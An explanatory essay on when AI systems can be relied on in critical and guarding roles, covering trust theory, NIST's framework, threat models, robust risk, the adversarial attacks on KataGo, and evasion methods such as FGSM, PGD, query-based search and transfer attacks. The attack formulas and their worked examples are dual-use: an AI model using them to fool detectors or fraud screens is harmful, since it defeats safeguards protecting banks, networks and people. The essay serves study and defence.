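# Trusting AI with critical decisions and security roles: what robustness to adversarial attacks requires

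## What does it mean to trust an AI system with a critical decision or a guard's job?

Engineers, standards bodies and regulators use the term "trustworthy AI" for systems whose properties justify people in relying on them. These properties include accuracy, fairness and privacy protection. Another is adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make a system fail. It matters most where failure would do serious harm and someone stands to gain from it. Those who might gain include a borrower who wants a loan the bank should refuse, a thief with a stolen card, and an army that wants the enemy's sensors to miss its missile launchers.

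Nearly all these systems are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data instead of rules written by a programmer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides them into two classes. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, for instance by marking a payment as suspicious. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and includes the language models behind chatbots. Organisations now use both classes for work in which mistakes can hurt people.

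### Deciding and guarding

An AI system in a deciding role makes a decision or gives a human a probable answer. For example, a diagnostic model flags a likely tumour on a scan, and a credit model estimates whether an applicant will repay. How much of the decision is left to a human varies a good deal.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, across five American metropolitan areas. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Many passengers use the service, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

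When AI advises the military, a human still makes the decision. The US Defense Department's Maven Smart System gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets in the video, an operator picks one, and the software ranks the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel. The operator then orders the strike. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Since late 2024, Maven has also included Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using the two together to draw up target lists by category, such as radar stations.

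Human analysts are still responsible for checking what Maven's models detect, but there are now far fewer of them per target. CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 did during the Iraq war. People who approve a machine's proposals at that pace are relying on the machine to get most of each proposal right.

A system in a guarding role watches over something, as a malware detector does when it inspects each file and blocks the ones that look hostile. A fraud screen scores each payment before the bank releases the money. A patrol planner decides where a small number of rangers or police officers should go tomorrow, based on where poachers or thieves are likely to strike. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) lists insurance fraud detection and crime prediction among the ordinary uses of AI. Part of Maven's work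 also resembles a sentry's. Before Maven, some drones filmed around the clock and no analyst ever looked at the footage. Computer-vision models now review the footage first and flag what a person should see.

The two roles overlap, but a guard is more likely to face deliberate attack. Most people around a driverless car want it to work, whereas a guard's inputs come partly from the people it is meant to stop, who choose those inputs with the guard in mind. A successful attack may also leave no trace, since a malware detector gives the same output when it passes a hostile file as when it passes a harmless one. In the 2026 overview *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, Kshirsagar calls silent failures, in which a model is confidently wrong, more dangerous than cases where it abstains.

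### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

In everyday English, people use "trust" and "rely on" interchangeably, but philosophers distinguish them. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) takes from Sanford Goldberg the definition that to rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. People rely in this way on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides. They can do so without believing that the thing will happen. For example, a motorist with worn brakes and no other car relies on the brakes while worrying about them.

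The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses Katherine Hawley's phrase to give the prevailing view, that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". Annette Baier proposed telling the two apart by how people properly react when things go wrong. Someone whose trust fails may feel betrayed, whereas someone who merely relied can only be disappointed. Hawley's example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, is a shelf that gives way under a vase, where feeling betrayed would be out of place.

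Theorists disagree about what the extra factor is. Baier thought it was the trusted person's goodwill. Russell Hardin thought it was that person's interest in keeping the relationship going, and others have proposed a moral commitment or obligation. A shelf has none of these, and someone could object that machines don't either, so they can be relied on but not trusted.

Ryan divides trust into five conditions. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may be betrayed by it, and supposes that it acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two. A thinner, "rational" account of trust ignores motives and requires only that the odds favour depending on someone. AI satisfies that account, but Ryan replies that it describes reliance rather than trust. In 2019 the European Commission's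 expert group on AI had asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people behind it, but Ryan holds that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarises an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and argue that artefacts have obligations of a kind. An artefact has functions, some from its design and some from what such things have historically been kept for, and these functions set norms for what it ought to do. On this view, a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has failed to do something it ought to have done, whether or not it has motives. Ferrario instead treats trust as a quantity that belongs to reliance, roughly how little a user monitors a system while still relying on it appropriately. By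 this measure, a user who has rightly stopped checking outputs trusts the system much more than one who relies on it but double-checks every output.

The objection seems right about motives, at least for a fraud screen or a vision model, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A network's operator still has to decide whether to let a malware detector run unmonitored, whether or not the detector is the sort of thing that could betray anyone. Ferrario's account is more useful for that decision because automation removes monitoring, both in the driverless car and in the targeting cell of 20.

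The classical accounts of trust also leave out the attacker. They describe two parties and look for good or ill will in the one who is trusted. When a thief gets a stolen card past a bank's fraud screen, the ill will is the thief's, and the screen has no intentions towards the bank at all. The bank would learn nothing about its exposure to thieves by confirming that the screen has no such intentions.

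The rest of this discussion needs only two definitions. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will perform, whether or not that expectation is justified. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of a system and its operator, that justify relying on the system for a given task. The definition includes the operator partly because of Ryan's worry about responsibility, and partly because a model that nobody watches or repairs gives weaker grounds for reliance than the same model with a careful operator. It includes the task because a system that is competent at one task may not be competent at another. For example, a model that reads chest scans well may be useless on knee scans.

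The definition of trustworthiness from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), also requires the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A hospital or bank has no good reason to rely on a system's robustness unless someone can demonstrate it, even if the system would in fact withstand every attack.

### NIST's list of characteristics

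The best-known list of what makes AI trustworthy comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics. NIST is now revising the framework.

| Characteristic | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job intended for it and goes on doing it under the expected conditions |
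| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and unauthorised access, and recovers or degrades gracefully when something goes wrong |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with it can get information about it, and somebody answers for its results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how it reached an output and what the output means in context |
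| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers look for harmful bias in data, computation and human judgment, and manage it |

NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base on which the other six rest, and "accountable and transparent" as a column that touches all of them. "Secure and resilient" is one of the blocks on top of the base, and NIST's description of it mentions adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to fool a model) and the poisoning of training data.

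NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and groups it with accuracy under validity and reliability, the base of its framework. It puts withstanding an attacker under security. This division is sensible, since different specialists do the two kinds of work, but it can mislead. NIST asks for accuracy tests on data representative of "conditions of expected use". A team could build such a test for a credit model from last year's applications without considering attacks, but for a guard, attack is the expected use. A malware detector that fails against people who write malware is therefore not valid or reliable, even though this division would class the failure as a security problem.

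NIST leaves the measures and thresholds for each characteristic of trustworthiness to human judgment in the particular setting. It warns that the characteristics can conflict; for example, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy. But it also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so strength in other characteristics cannot make up for weakness to attack.

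### Adversaries and threat models

An adversary, or attacker, is a person, group or program that deliberately tries to make a system fail. Adversaries need not be skilled or malicious. The term covers a student who pads an essay to get a higher score from an automatic marker as well as a foreign intelligence service.

Because adversaries differ so much, security engineers assess a system against a written threat model rather than against every possible attacker. The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but also by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs.

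In the fraud screen example, a threat model might assume that the thief wants the bank to approve payments on a stolen card, and knows that the bank scores payments but does not know the formula. It might also assume that the thief can choose the shop, the amount and the hour but cannot change the card's past spending, and can make ten attempts before the bank blocks the card. If an employee leaks the formula, or the thief buys a thousand cards instead of one, the bank faces a harsher threat model, and a screen that held up under the first may fail under the second.

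Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly under every attack that a stated threat model allows. A claim that a product is robust is therefore incomplete without a threat model, just as a claim that a bridge is strong is incomplete without a load. Any permitted attack that works counts against the system, however many others it has resisted.

### Attack and accident

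AI systems also fail without being attacked. Rain covers a camera lens, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a storm damages a type of building that wasn't in the training images. These accidental failures are a serious problem. Kshirsagar reports that noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts reduce accuracy by an average of 18 to 41 percentage points across five safety-critical benchmarks, though this is a summary figure from an overview and is more useful as a sense of scale than as a precise estimate. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental failures out of their taxonomy because the study of attacks is a separate field.

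Checksums, an example from outside AI, show why protection against accidents needs to be judged separately from protection against attackers. A checksum is a short number calculated from data by a public formula, and computers often attach one to data they send over a cable or store in a ZIP file. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the data if the numbers differ. A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so data that static has thoroughly scrambled will pass the check about once in 4.3 billion times. But someone who alters the data on purpose can run the same formula on the altered version, attach the new number, and pass every time. A longer checksum would catch more accidental errors but would not slow the attacker down. A different design would help, such as a calculation that requires a secret key.

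Learned models can have the same gap, and it is harder to see in them. Vassilev and colleagues cite well-known cases where small, deliberate changes to images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve towards oncoming lanes and image classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. People looking for a weakness made these changes, and ordinary dirt or glare would be unlikely to reproduce them. Waymo's 270 million miles are strong evidence about the hazards of ordinary traffic, since its cars met those hazards in roughly the proportions in which they occur on the streets. The crash figures do not measure how a car would fare against someone who had studied it and set out to deceive it. Assessing that requires a different kind of evidence, though the result may be reassuring.

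Three kinds of attack come up again and again:

- Evasion is changing an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong.
- Poisoning is corrupting the data a model learns from.
- Prompt injection is placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that it obeys them instead of its user or operator.

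## Why is high average accuracy not enough when someone wants the system to fail?

A published accuracy figure for an AI system is usually an average, the share of a large set of test cases that the model answers correctly. It predicts how the model will do on new cases that resemble the test cases. It predicts much less when an attacker chooses the cases, because the attacker looks for ones the model gets wrong.

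The argument against relying on accuracy alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation should give a system a critical role only if reliance on the system in that role is justified.
2. Where somebody stands to gain from the system's failure, reliance is justified only if the system is adversarially robust under a realistic threat model.
3. Present systems are not robust enough for many critical roles.
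4. Organisations should therefore not give them those roles without other safeguards.

This conclusion does not rule out giving an AI system a critical role if something else, such as a spending limit or a human check, stops a successful attack from doing serious harm. It also does not apply to the many uses in which nobody gains from a failure, such as predicting when a lift will need maintenance.

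### Standard risk and robust risk

Two formulas make the difference between average and worst-case performance exact. The usual measure of a model's error is its standard risk:

standard risk = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and the loss measures how bad the model's answer is. E is the average over inputs as they normally occur. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, standard risk is the error rate.

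Robust risk adds an attacker:

robust risk = E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

For each input, the attacker applies the most damaging change d that the threat model allows, and the formula averages the results. For images, the allowed changes are often all those below a fixed size, called the perturbation budget. For a card payment, they might be any change to the shop, the amount and the hour. Leaving the input unchanged is normally also allowed, in which case robust risk is never lower than standard risk.

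Suppose a malware detector catches 990 of 1,000 hostile files, an error rate of 1%, but attackers could get 600 of those 990 past it by making allowed changes that leave the files working. Its robust risk, which counts both the files it misses and those attackers could disguise, is 61%. A rival product catches only 970 files, but attackers could disguise just 100 of them, so its error rate is 3% and its robust risk is 13%. A buyer who expects attacks should choose the rival, even though it is less accurate on unaltered files. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to report accuracy both with and without attacks for this sort of reason.

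*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) shows the same contrast in a simpler setting by testing whether a model that generates chess moves has learned the rules. One test opponent plays random legal moves. Another picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Both opponents play only legal moves, so if the model makes more illegal moves against the second, the difference comes entirely from how that opponent chooses its moves.

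### Repeated attempts

Robust risk still averages over inputs, whereas many attackers need to succeed only once. If a mail filter misses one hostile message in 1,000 and each attempt is independent, the chance that it stops n hostile messages in a row is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
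| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A limit on attempts is therefore strong protection, as long as attackers cannot get round it. With ten tries on one card, the card thief from the earlier threat model has about a 1% chance of getting a payment past a fraud screen with this miss rate. With a thousand cards, the thief has 10,000 tries and will almost certainly succeed at least once. If the bank cuts the miss rate to one in 10,000, the thief needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, but a program may be able to make them easily.

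Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help the attacker or the defender. An unchanged model usually gives the same answer to the same file, so an attacker gains nothing by sending it again. But an attacker who sees which messages get through can adjust the next one, and will do better than the table suggests. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on what they already knew about phishing.

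Attackers can also reuse an attack once they find it. Every copy of a given version of a malware detector has the same weaknesses, so a file that gets past one customer's copy will probably get past all the others. One such file among millions would hardly change the detector's average accuracy.

### The Go programs

Researchers have tested whether highly capable systems are hard to attack, using programs that play the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

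In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually difficult to exploit. A program that trains by playing Go has faced an opponent in every game, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

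The researchers trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but not its internal numbers. The attacking program learned only from its own moves, so training rewarded it for beating this one opponent rather than teaching it to imitate good play.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by reaching positions where KataGo passed too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

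Researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, which lures the program into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 97.3% against the original. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

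KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the game records. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and still won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*. The safety of a group of stones depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu was a little over 70% confident that the network had learned a simple way of counting liberties that works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training did little to replace it with the correct method. If he is right, the high average success rate helped cause the weakness, because ring positions were too rare in training to matter.

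### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its practice games. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks made against it. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

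Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and tried two more in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer. Some people had suspected that the convolutional design caused the flaw. The table gives the results, plus the 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

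| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
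| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then kept it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between them are subtle to humans, and that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring.

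Known attacks were easy to stop, and each defended version beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. Extra search also sometimes made a new attack almost useless, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. But every defended version lost often to some newly trained attacker, usually one that had needed only a fraction of the computation spent on KataGo.

These experiments support only the claim that great skill does not by itself make a system robust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attackers also practised against a frozen copy of the program for as long as they liked, which the operators of many real systems would not allow. The experiments do not show whether larger or newer models are more robust in other fields.

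The win rates also describe networks that KataGo no longer uses for training. Its training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all their predecessors. The project rates its networks by having them play one another, which measures ordinary playing strength. A network could rate highly and still have the ring weakness, as the best network of 2022 did. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost, which is a reason for caution, but it was a different and weaker network.

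### Human error, software bugs and insurance

People can be fooled too. Fraudsters deceive bank clerks, and phishing works on humans. This is a good reason not to demand perfect robustness from AI. If a detector misses 2% of attacks and the analyst it replaces would miss 5%, the detector is an improvement.

But the comparison has to be of performance under attack, which average accuracy does not measure. KataGo is better than every human in ordinary play, but it plays worse than an amateur against the ring attacker.

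Attackers can also practise on software more easily than on people. Someone who tries to fool bank clerks risks arrest with each attempt, and a story that convinces one clerk may not convince the next. With a copy of a detector, an attacker can practise in private, then use what works on every other copy.

Some attackers have to deceive both a system and a person, as when a phishing page must get past a detector and then convince the reader. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) cites academic studies and real phishing pages as evidence that attackers can evade the detectors. That paper and *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) therefore examine how people respond to pages that evade detection.

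Flaws in a neural network can be harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software. Banks and hospitals use large programs even though they all have bugs, but programmers can usually fix a bug once they find it and check that the fix works. KataGo's passing flaw was similar, because adding one rule ended it. The ring flaw was part of what the network had learned, so there was no faulty line of code to correct, and training on examples left nearby versions of the flaw in place.

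When the stakes are high, organisations also surround buggy software with backups, access controls and monitoring, and the conclusion of the argument is that they should do the same for AI. A Chinese government tax office did not have enough of these safeguards. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) report in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They think that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have protected the office better than the face check.

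A third objection is to the first premise. It may be reasonable to rely on an untrustworthy system if somebody will compensate the victims when it fails, as happens with insurance and refunds for card fraud.

Losses are harder to recover from an attacker than from an honest customer. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may order it, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. Reusable attacks are also hard to insure against. Insurers spread risk across customers whose losses are mostly separate, but one working attack could hit every customer with the same model in the same week. To set a price, the insurer would need to estimate how likely that is, which means assessing the model's robustness. Some harms, such as a strike on the wrong building, cannot be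 undone with money. Compensation can replace robustness where losses are financial, fairly small and unlikely to come all at once.

### Do real attackers use machine-learning methods?

Much of the research on attacks relies on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input, and so which parts an attacker should alter. Calculating one normally requires a copy of the model. If criminals never calculate gradients, the danger described in this research may hardly exist outside laboratories.

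Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no evidence of any cases that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which human experts then needed to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks that still worked.

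The finding appears to have held up. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. Outsiders lack the access they would need, and technical constraints on network traffic limit how an attacker can alter it.

This is a strong objection to some research, and to defences that stop only gradient-based attacks. It is a much weaker objection to the premise that guards need robustness, because a guard has to withstand an attack however the attacker finds it. If decades-old tricks get past a modern detector, the detector is weak against attackers with few resources, which is worse than being weak only against experts. According to the 2026 intrusion study, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of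 the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also describes how an attacker could do better than guessing without calculating gradients, by trying random small changes, keeping the best, and repeating.

The lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that attacks do not happen, since a successful evasion may go unnoticed. Still, a defender with a limited budget should worry more about common attacks than about ones nobody has seen. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include the money, time and skill an attack requires. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

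### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues challenge the second premise more directly. They argue that most companies should not build robust models, because such models cost more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Their calculation compares an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the expected number of mistakes per input is:

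- for the ordinary model, (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which simplifies to 1 − A + Ap
- for the robust model, 1 − A + z

The two are equal when z = Ap. If accuracy (A) is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs (p), the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points (z), so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for the robust model.

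The result depends heavily on assuming equal costs. Raff and colleagues say that an attack may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake, as with the fraudulent loan. If an attack costs only ten times as much, the robust model's accuracy can fall to about 86.3% under the same comparison.

The share of attacks, p, is also hard to estimate, because attackers respond to success. A fraud screen might face few attacks until a thief finds a method that works and sells it to others, after which last year's value of p is useless. Raff and colleagues recognise that a slower shift will also occur, as companies fix their other weaknesses and attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

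They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for firms whose models are built into other companies' products. These exceptions cover many of the critical roles at issue here. For most other companies, they recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting who can query a model and having people check a random sample of its outputs. These are the kind of safeguards the argument's conclusion requires, so the disagreement is over whether the protection has to be in the model itself.

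### What security staff in finance report

Banks are among Raff and colleagues' exceptions, and a small study gives some idea of how bank security staff see the issue. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) draws on 14 survey responses and interviews with six practitioners, four from banks and two from consultancies. Cyber threat intelligence is the work of gathering and analysing information about likely attackers.

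The leader of a cyber defence team said the team would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against data poisoning and model manipulation. Karaosman and colleagues conclude that practitioners treat robustness as a precondition for trusting AI in critical systems. Explainability was another precondition. Interviewees said that analysts stop paying attention to alerts nobody can explain, and that auditors will not accept decisions based on them.

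Five of the 14 survey respondents (35.7%) said they had directly encountered attacks such as evasion or poisoning. Another eight knew of such attacks but had not experienced them. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 28.6%, for direct encounters with "adversarial risks", but in the body that number is the share of respondents who had seen misuse of customer-facing systems such as chatbots.

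Five people are far too few to show how common these attacks are. The respondents volunteered, only eight of the 14 worked in finance, and the survey did not record how serious the attacks were or what methods the attackers used. The answers are still some evidence that attacks on AI models happen outside laboratories. Ten of the 14 expected AI-driven tools to dominate financial cybersecurity within five years.

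## How do attackers make a well-trained model fail?

The finance survey mentions evasion attacks, which target a trained model, and poisoning attacks, which target a model during training. Prompt injection targets language models in use, and an attacker can carry it out by writing text, without mathematics.

### The arithmetic of evasion

Evasion is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

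score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

Suppose this classifier blocks any input that scores above zero. Each of its 1,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker's input scores 0.2. The attacker can shift each feature by at most 0.03. The attacker reduces the score most by lowering every feature with a positive weight and raising every feature with a negative one, each by the full 0.03. Each shift takes 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 off the score, so 1,000 of them take off 0.3. The score drops to −0.1 and the input gets through.

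Random shifts of the same size have almost no effect, because about half raise the score and half lower it. They typically change the total by only 0.0003 × √1000, or about 0.0095, which is far too little to bring a score of 0.2 below zero.

More generally, suppose a model has n features with weights of size m, and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε. The worst shift moves the score by εmn, which is about √n times as far as a random shift moves it (about εm√n). That ratio is about 32 for 1,000 features and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor guide to how a model will fare against an attacker.

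Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction made a mistake more likely, the error rate rose to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

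### Gradient attacks on neural networks

A neural network has no single list of weights for an attacker to read off. But the gradient does the same job near any one input, since it shows which way to move each feature to make the model's error worse. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, given its correct answer y, and keeps only the plus or minus sign for each feature. The attacker then moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign. The method takes one gradient calculation and one step. It finds the worst possible change exactly for a linear classifier with two classes, but only approximates it for a neural network.

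Using this approximation with the same budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training similar networks on digits with random noise hardly helped, as they still misread at least 86.2% of the attacked digits.

One large step can overshoot, because a network's gradient changes from place to place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule for a single step:

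xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within the budget if a step takes it outside. For example, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, a feature that has already moved by 0.03 stays there if the next step would push it further.

Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points within the budget, in case one run gets stuck. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that made PGD a standard test, reports runs from 100,000 starting points around a single image. It argues from experiments, without a proof, that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

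Small changes to an image are enough to make an ordinary model fail. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used 100 steps of PGD to attack an image classifier that was right 94.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they could change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, accuracy fell to 66.5%. It fell to 3.7% with three levels and to 0.7% with eight, which is about the 0.03 of the linear example.

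An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer, such as "harmless". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that these targeted attacks need only modestly larger changes than attacks that accept any wrong answer. They found no pair of starting class and target class for which a targeted attack was impractical.

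### Attacks without a copy of the model

Outsiders who can send inputs to a model and see its scores can estimate the gradient by nudging one feature at a time and recording how the score changes. For the 1,000-feature classifier, this takes about 1,000 queries per step, so a cap on queries makes the attack harder.

Other searches do not estimate a gradient. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used one to create images on which two classifiers would confidently disagree. Their program generated 22 candidate images, scored them using the probabilities the classifiers returned, moved the search towards the best ones, and repeated this up to 500 times. It produced the 1,008 images they wanted, although all four classifiers in the study had gone through adversarial training. The result shows that a search can succeed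 using only the classifiers' outputs. Because the images were new rather than slightly altered photographs, it does not show how small a change such a search needs.

An attacker who can make very few queries can still exploit transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool others. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses its gradients to make adversarial examples, and then tries those examples on the real target.

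Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models, using a group of twelve networks that voted together on handwritten digits. Attacks designed against the whole group caused an error rate of 91.1%, and attacks designed against just one member still caused the group to err 87.9% of the time, so combining models offered little protection.

Different models also often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

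Keeping a model secret makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, because an attack developed on one model can also work on another. This transfer is not certain, and the attacker's changes must also work outside the laboratory. For instance, someone who alters malware to evade a detector has to keep the malware working.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers know how to find adversarial examples, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) observe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation of why they exist is widely accepted. The cause matters in practice because removing adversarial examples may reduce accuracy if they come from the same patterns that make models accurate. If they are stray errors, better training might remove them without any tradeoff.

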